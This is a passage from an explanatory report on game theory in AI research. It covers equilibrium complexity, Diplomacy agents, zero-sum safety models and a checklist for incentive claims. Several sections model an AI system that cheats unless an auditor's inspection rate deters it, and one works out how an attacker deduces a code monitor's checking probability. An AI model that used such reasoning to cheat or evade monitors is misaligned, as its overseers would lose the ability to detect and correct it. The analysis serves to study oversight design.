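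A stricter standard is *swap regret*, which measures how much a player would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. In the example, each agent would have gained 0.1 per round by dropping the extra step. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reviews the result that algorithms without swap regret lead to correlated equilibrium, which never includes strictly dominated actions. Even then, play may not settle down. Piliouras and colleagues show that the players' strategies can keep changing chaotically in very small games.

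### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

Learning algorithms might fail to reach a Nash equilibrium because they are poor or because finding one is hard. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou gave strong evidence that finding one is hard by proving that the problem is *PPAD-complete* for games with four or more players. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) describes how others extended the result to three players and proves it for two.

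PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution must exist but may be hard to find. One example uses a network of one-way streets in which each junction has at most one street in and one street out. If some junction has a way out but no way in, the route that starts there must end somewhere, so there is at least one other end. But if each junction has an n-bit address, there can be 2ⁿ junctions, and the route may pass through most of them. PPAD contains the problems that one can translate into finding another end, and a PPAD-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that finding an equilibrium can't be NP-complete in the usual sense, because NP consists of yes-or-no questions and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes.

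With three or more players, the equilibrium probabilities may be irrational, so a computer can't write them out in full, and the original theorem therefore allows a small error. Finding the exact equilibrium is complete for another complexity class, FIXP, according to *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026).

These theorems still stand, but nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems have no fast algorithm. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, because a proposed equilibrium is quick to check. Whether P differs from NP was still an open question on December 3, 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Some evidence for hardness comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several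 papers that derive PPAD's hardness from assumptions such as the one behind Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

Some sharper claims about approximate equilibria rely on a conjecture about PPAD that is similar to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that this doesn't directly contradict the PPAD conjecture, because the new algorithms reduce the exponent in the running time only by logarithmic factors, which the PPAD conjecture already allows.

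Approximate equilibria are easier to compute, but only to a limited accuracy. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the best polynomial-time guarantee for two-player games is now an ε of about 0.31. Li and Li (2026) obtained it in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, using an algorithm and proof that OpenAI's Codex developed. This is a loose standard. In the audit game with a penalty of 4, suppose the system always complies and the auditor never inspects. The system could gain 1 by cheating, which is 0.2 of its payoff range of 5, so this profile meets the standard even though nothing deters cheating. The guarantees get worse with more players. Deng and colleagues show that if the PPAD conjecture is true, for every ε below 1 there is some number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that accuracy.

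Because Nash equilibria can be hard to compute, some computer scientists doubt that they predict play in large games. Piliouras and colleagues quote Kamal Jain: "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market." But hardness results apply to the worst cases among games of a given size, and the games that arise in practice may be easier. The small games in this report are easy to solve by hand or computer. Correlated equilibrium avoids the problem, because a linear program can find one even in two-player games where finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable.

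### Three or more players

The results for two-player zero-sum games also fail with three or more players, even if all the payoffs add up to zero. Any general-sum game becomes zero-sum if we add an idle player whose payoff is minus the sum of the others'. In the stag hunt, this player gets −8 when both hunters choose stag, −6 when both choose hare and −3 otherwise. The hunters face the same choice as before, so the game still has two very different equilibria. By the same construction, finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as finding one of a two-player general-sum game.

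Additional players also make alliances possible. Suppose each of three agents names one of the others. If two name each other, the third pays each of them 1, and otherwise nobody pays. Each agent therefore wants to be in the pair that forms. An agent that the other two exclude gets −2 whatever it does, so −2 is the most any agent can guarantee itself. The three guarantees add up to −6, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game the guarantees v and −v always add up to zero. Since the actual payoffs still add up to zero, the agents together get 6 more than their guarantees, and how that 6 is divided depends on which pair forms, if any.

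Self-play can still succeed without the guarantees. It produced superhuman agents for six-player poker, where players have little opportunity to cooperate. The board game Diplomacy is a harder case.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players write their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, so players need allies who expect the same moves. Researchers often use the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk. If nobody wins, the players divide a total score of 1 in proportion to the squares of their center counts, so the game is effectively zero-sum.

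Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. On each turn, it selects candidate moves, uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among them, and trains its neural networks on the result.

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA on a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against top human players and scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. But when they trained other agents solely to defeat DORA, the best of these won 90.5% of the time, or 85.8% when DORA searched for extra moves during play. They note that exploiting a fixed agent is much easier than training one that is hard to exploit, because the exploiter doesn't need to balance its own probabilities. Superhuman strength therefore does not prove that an agent is hard to exploit, even in a two-player zero-sum game.

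In each seven-player game, one agent played against six copies of another, so an agent as good as its opponents would score 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games. The "human-start" agent used the same kind of self-play as DORA, but it began from networks trained on human games and drew its candidate moves from the human-trained network throughout.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
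|---|---|---|
| **DORA** | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| **SearchBot** | DORA | 1.1% |
| **DORA** | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| **DORA, second training run** | DORA | 3.2% |
| **Human-start agent** | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| **Human-start agent** | DORA | 3.2% |
| **DORA** | Human-start agent | 2.2% |

DORA dominates a table full of its own copies but does worse than average among agents that play like humans. Two runs of the same method also each do badly among copies of the other. Weakness at the larger game could explain DORA's poor result among humanlike agents, but not the results between runs. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each run found a different equilibrium, with its own conventions about who supports whom. If so, the agents failed for the same reason as the two polite agents with mismatched protocols. The evidence is indirect because the researchers couldn't verify that any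 of these populations was at an equilibrium.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) points out that self-play can still settle on conventions people don't use, even with unlimited computing power. For instance, an agent that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

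### Anchoring to human play

Their solution was to make the agent pay for departing from human behavior. If τ is a policy that imitates human games, each player in training maximizes

u(π) − λ KL(π ‖ τ),

where u(π) is the player's expected payoff from the policy π and λ is the weight on staying close to τ. This has the same form as the objective in RLHF, with τ as the reference model.

An example shows how this selects an equilibrium. Suppose two allies each attack from the north or the south and each get a payoff of 1 if they choose the same direction, and human players choose north 90% of the time. Ordinary self-play could settle on either direction. With λ = 1, the only equilibrium is for both allies to choose north about 96% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the anchor is too weak to rule out an equilibrium in which both almost always choose south, contrary to the human convention.

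Bakhtin and colleagues found that self-play starting from a human-trained policy, but without an anchor to that policy, still moved away from strategies that work well with people. So they kept the anchor throughout training. They also drew λ, the strength of the anchor, at random so that the agent would learn to expect players who follow human habits to different degrees. The agent itself used a low λ to respond well to those players.

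Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one AI agent and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of all players with more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo rating. The anchor gave the agent information that the rules and payoffs of Diplomacy don't contain, namely which of the many possible conventions its human opponents would follow.

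### Are zero-sum models of AI safety prudent?

Developers who don't know an AI system's goals could assume the worst and model it as a player whose gain is always their loss. One advantage is that the resulting maximin strategy depends only on the developers' own payoffs, so its guarantee holds whatever the system's goals are. In the audit game, inspecting every job gives the auditor −1 even if the estimate of the penalty is wrong or the system is indifferent to penalties.

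Securing the guarantee can mean giving up a better payoff. An auditor who knows that the penalty is between 3 and 5 can deter cheating by committing to inspect 26% of jobs, for a payoff of −0.26. If nothing deters the system, the same commitment gives −4 × 0.74 − 0.26 = −3.22. If w is the probability that the system is undeterrable, the commitment has an expected payoff of −0.26 − 2.96w, so inspecting everything, which gives −1, is better only if w is above 25%. If undetected cheating lowers the auditor's payoff by 100 instead of 4, the threshold falls to 1%. Worst-case assumptions therefore make most sense when a failure would be catastrophic and a full defense is practical.

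Zero-sum models make less sense as predictions of what the system will do. They leave no room for deterrence through penalties, or for honest communication and bargains that benefit both sides. They would also count any benefit to an aligned system as a loss to the developer. When both sides reason this way, caution can make both worse off. In the weapons game, accelerating is each state's maximin strategy, and it leads to payoffs of 1 each instead of 2 each.

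Zero-sum models are better suited to proving that something is impossible. If no method works in every zero-sum game, then no method works in every general-sum game either, because zero-sum games are a special case. Mattsson and colleagues use this setting to study an AI that gives public advice to a defender and an attacker. They don't claim that most real conflicts are zero-sum, but choose the assumption because it lets them define helpfulness and harmfulness precisely. (To show that a competent AI can hurt the defender it is trying to help, they have to use general-sum games.)

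The main theorem assumes that both players have too little computing power to solve every such game themselves, and that the attacker can compute anything the defender can. In almost all two-player zero-sum games, knowing one side's optimal strategy makes the other side's much easier to find. For example, if the attacker learns that the monitor should check code with probability 3/4, it knows that the monitor must be indifferent between the two channels. If q is the attacker's probability of using code, then 2(1 − q) = 6q, so q = 1/4. In larger games, the attacker solves a system of such equations, which is easier than solving the original game. So if the defender can always use public advice to play optimally, the attacker can too.

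The theorem doesn't apply if the AI can tell attackers from defenders or advise the defender in private. Some companies already give only vetted users early access to their most capable models, though an attacker who can pass for a defender would get the same advice.

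## Other common errors in informal game theory

Many game theory terms resemble everyday words or machine learning terms, so it's easy to draw conclusions that their definitions don't support. Researchers have documented some of the errors below in published work. The others are possible pitfalls.

### Calling a best response dominant

People may mistakenly call a strategy dominant because it is the best response to what the other player is doing. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) includes a game in which a player's best response is not a dominant strategy.

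| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down strictly dominates Up for the row player. Left is the column player's best response to Down, but it isn't dominant, because against Up the column player gets 0 from Left and 2 from Right. The column player therefore has an incentive to choose Left only if the row player is likely enough to choose Down.

A strategy that is dominant in a single round may also be a poor rule for a longer interaction. "Always choose Down" is not dominant in the repeated game, because if the row player keeps choosing Up, an attentive column player will switch to Right, and the players will get 3 and 2 per round instead of 2 and 1.

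### Confusing repeated training with a repeated game

The folk theorem applies to a repeated game only if the players can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. Suppose a developer trains two policies against each other on a million rounds of the prisoner's dilemma about autonomous weapons. If the policies' inputs don't include earlier rounds, each policy is just a probability of limiting. Neither can punish the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to accelerate. It would be a mistake to apply the folk theorem because there are many rounds and conclude that mutual restraint can also be an equilibrium.

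*An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2007) similarly distinguishes a fixed pair of players from a large population that is randomly matched each round. Members of a fixed pair may try to influence each other. In a large enough anonymous population, a player is unlikely to meet the same opponent again soon, so maximizing the current round's payoff is approximately optimal.

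The opposite mistake is to judge learning in a repeated game by the equilibrium of a single round. Shoham and colleagues found that, apart from work on regret, the results they surveyed mostly asked whether algorithms converge to such an equilibrium. They argued that this is not a worthwhile goal in itself, and separated five aims that researchers had run together:

- computing equilibria
- describing how people or other natural agents learn
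- finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with one another
- designing agents that cooperate to control a system
- designing an agent that earns a high reward against a given class of opponents

Convergence to equilibrium matters for some of these aims but not others. A team of cooperating controllers, for instance, cannot deviate from its program, so the developer should measure the team's total reward.

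Shoham and colleagues had pointed out that the winners of rock-paper-scissors tournaments never play the equilibrium strategy. Fudenberg and Levine agreed that there had been a "rush to equilibrium", but on this example they replied that someone will win in any case, so the relevant question is whether the whole population resembles an equilibrium. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, objected that some problems are not usefully treated as games. In robot soccer, 22 players each make a decision ten times a second, and Stone saw little hope of finding any kind of equilibrium with the methods of the time.

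### Treating a converged training run as an equilibrium

It is a mistake to conclude that no agent could do better just because training has stopped changing the agents' policies. Research on pricing algorithms shows why. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that two simple learning algorithms, each setting prices for a simulated firm, settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price for one period, the other did too, and then both prices recovered. They interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment.

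Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced this pattern in 1,024 pairs of algorithms. They turned learning off and calculated each algorithm's best response to its partner's fixed strategy. In all but one pair, at least one algorithm could have done better, and the average gain from switching to a best response was 17.5%. The one-period price cut that Calvano and colleagues had tested was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, so testing only that deviation would have missed a profitable one in most pairs.

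The supposed punishment also had little to do with undercutting. In 960 pairs, the other firm cut its price even after the researchers forced its rival to raise prices. When the algorithms faced a scripted rival that charged a high price until it was undercut and the competitive price forever after, 77% of them undercut it within four periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that high prices survive because the algorithms explore less and less during training, so they never discover which deviations would be profitable. This outcome resembles a self-confirming equilibrium.

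Calvano and colleagues had already reported that about half of their runs passed a test for Nash equilibrium along the path of play, and that few were subgame perfect. Their test appears to have checked single changes of action, whereas the best responses in the later study could involve a sequence of changes. The later study used one market model and algorithms that store their estimates in a table, so its figures may not carry over to neural networks. Training five pairs until their policies were stable reduced the average gain to 10.4%.

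A related error is to specify only what agents do on the equilibrium path. A record of high prices doesn't show how the firms would respond to a price cut. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that high prices that learning algorithms have merely locked in are not a Nash equilibrium unless they would also be one in a single round. By contrast, a strategy that responds to any price cut by charging the competitive price forever can be subgame perfect if the firms are patient enough. To claim an equilibrium, a researcher has to specify the complete strategies and compare them with every alternative strategy, or prove that a smaller set of comparisons is enough.

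### Holding the other agents' policies fixed

A prediction can fail when an analyst changes the environment but assumes the agents' policies will stay fixed, as the same pricing experiments show. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired algorithms from different training runs with learning off. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. When Calvano and colleagues did the same with learning on, the firms' extra profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the maximum, then partly recovered as the algorithms adapted to their new partners. A regulator who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that making firms swap algorithms would end high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accordingly limit their conclusion to frozen policies.

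Another error is to predict the long-term effects of changing a game by assuming that the agents will keep their old strategies. In the terms of Hammond and colleagues, this treats an anticipated intervention as an unanticipated one. Economists call the general objection the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in the 1970s that people change their behavior when a government changes its policy. A long-term prediction requires solving the changed game or simulating further learning.

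### Reading a local equilibrium as a global one

One possible error is to treat the result of gradient-based training as an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Such training improves a policy through small changes, so at best it can establish a *local* Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its strategy slightly. Suppose the auditor's strategy is fixed and a system that cheats by an amount x, between 0 and 1, gets a payoff of 2x² − x. Training that starts below x = 1/4 leads to full compliance, because each small reduction in cheating raises the payoff. But full compliance has a payoff of 0 and full cheating has a payoff of 1, so a system that could make a large change would cheat.

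Training can even converge to a point that is not a local equilibrium. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) describes a family of examples that includes the following game. Player 1 chooses a number x and gets −x² − 3xy, while player 2 chooses y and gets y²/2 + xy. Both choosing 0 is not a local equilibrium, because player 2's payoff when x = 0 is y²/2, so it could gain by moving in either direction. Yet if both players follow their gradients in small steps, they converge to 0. When y rises above 0, player 1 lowers x toward −1.5y. Once x reaches −1.5y, player 2's payoff has a slope of y + x = −0.5y, which pushes y back down.

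Gradient training can also miss real equilibria. If both players get −x² − 3xy − y², then x = y = 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because either player would lose by moving alone. But both gain if they move equally far in opposite directions, so training from almost any nearby starting point moves them away from the equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues found that a standard reinforcement learning method would almost surely avoid the global Nash equilibrium in many randomly generated control problems. A paper that reports convergence should therefore also test large deviations, for example by training a new opponent from scratch against the final policy.

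### Claiming subgame perfection without subgames

Subgame perfection guarantees that a threat is credible only if the threatened reaction starts a subgame. In the earlier example of small and large cheats, an empty shutdown threat survived because the developer couldn't tell which kind of cheating had occurred. An empty threat can survive even if the hidden detail affects no one's payoff. For example, if the system privately sees a coin toss before it moves, the only subgame is again the whole game, so subgame perfection doesn't rule out the threat.

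Claims of subgame perfection can be misplaced, and the vocabulary of poker research makes this error more likely. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) gives poker as an example of a game whose only subgame is the whole game. But *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) uses "subgame" for a collection of trees that together contain every point the players might confuse with one another, such as everything that could follow a bet under all possible deals. Even if a program solves these collections, it is uninformative to call its strategy subgame perfect in the usual sense, because every Nash equilibrium of poker is.

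### Calling every social dilemma a prisoner's dilemma

People often call any failure to cooperate a prisoner's dilemma, but the remedy depends on which game the agents are playing. One can distinguish the main cases by asking what a player would do if it were sure the other would cooperate, and what it would do if it were sure the other would not.

| | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection |
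|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Defect | Defect |
| **Stag hunt** | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Chicken** | Defect | Cooperate |

For example, suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to test their models thoroughly or rush. If this is a stag hunt, convincing each company that the other will test is enough to get both to test, without fines. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company convinced that the other will test still does better by rushing.

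Cobben and colleagues criticize earlier tests of AI systems for concentrating on conflict and neglecting failures of coordination. They told GPT-5.1 to match each of 604 strategic AI risks to every plausible type of game from a list of six, and it chose three types per risk on average. This shows that a short description of a risk usually isn't enough to determine the payoffs, though it doesn't establish which game any real situation is. Researchers should justify the order of payoffs they assume before drawing conclusions from the name of the game.

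### Adding payoffs that have no common scale

Claims that one outcome is best for the group often rely on adding the players' payoffs. In the game of chicken between two delivery robots, the payoffs total 12 if both yield (6 each) and 9 if one goes and the other yields (7 and 2). Multiplying the first robot's payoffs by ten doesn't change how it plays, but the totals become 66 if both yield and 72 if only the first robot goes, so the "best" outcome changes.

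Adding payoffs is legitimate if the researcher has a reason to put them on one scale, such as a shared unit of money and a decision to count everyone's money equally. Cobben and colleagues add payoffs that a language model wrote for both sides on a scale from −10 to 10. They found that chicken was the only game in which the exact numbers affected which outcome counted as best. They also considered multiplying the players' gains over their worst payoffs. This product ranks outcomes the same way whatever unit each player's payoffs are in. In the robots' game it is 6 × 6 = 36 if both yield and 7 × 2 = 14 if one goes, and multiplying one robot's payoffs by ten doesn't change the order.

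### Testing language models against the wrong equilibrium

An equilibrium is a useful benchmark only if it belongs to the game the players faced. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that the first version of their own study broke this rule in several ways. They had calculated a target bluffing rate of 34% from payoffs that differed from those in the prompts. In an equilibrium of the actual game, players bluff with two thirds of their low numbers. The recorded rate seemed to converge on 34%, but much of the drift came from empty answers that the software counted as honest claims. When the models did answer, they bluffed with 48% to 64% of their low numbers.

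They had also compared cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the backward-induction prediction for a game with a known final round, although the models were never told the number of rounds. In an auction, the software replaced unusable answers with the equilibrium bid, so a model that failed to answer appeared to play perfectly.

A model's correct answer to a famous game may not show strategic reasoning. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) examines whether models compute equilibria or recall textbook solutions. One test is to add a constant to a player's payoffs or multiply them by a positive number, which leaves the equilibria unchanged and so shouldn't change the answer. Training on solved examples of small, freshly generated games raised the success rate on larger, unfamiliar games from 2% to 61%, where success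 meant an exploitability below 0.10. Researchers measuring reasoning should therefore use games with new payoffs as well as the standard ones.

### A checklist for incentive claims

A reader can ask these questions of any paper that says an AI system has an incentive to do something:

1. Who are the players, what does each know when it acts, and where do the payoffs come from?
2. Did the experiment use the same game as the analysis?
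3. Which solution concept does the claim rely on, and does it hold in every equilibrium or only in some?
4. Do the strategies cover situations that never arose, and are the planned reactions there credible?
5. If the agents were trained, which deviations did the researchers test?
6. Can the other agents adapt, and do they know about the change in question?
7. Will the same agents meet again, and will they remember?
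8. Would the conclusion survive multiplying one player's payoffs by ten?
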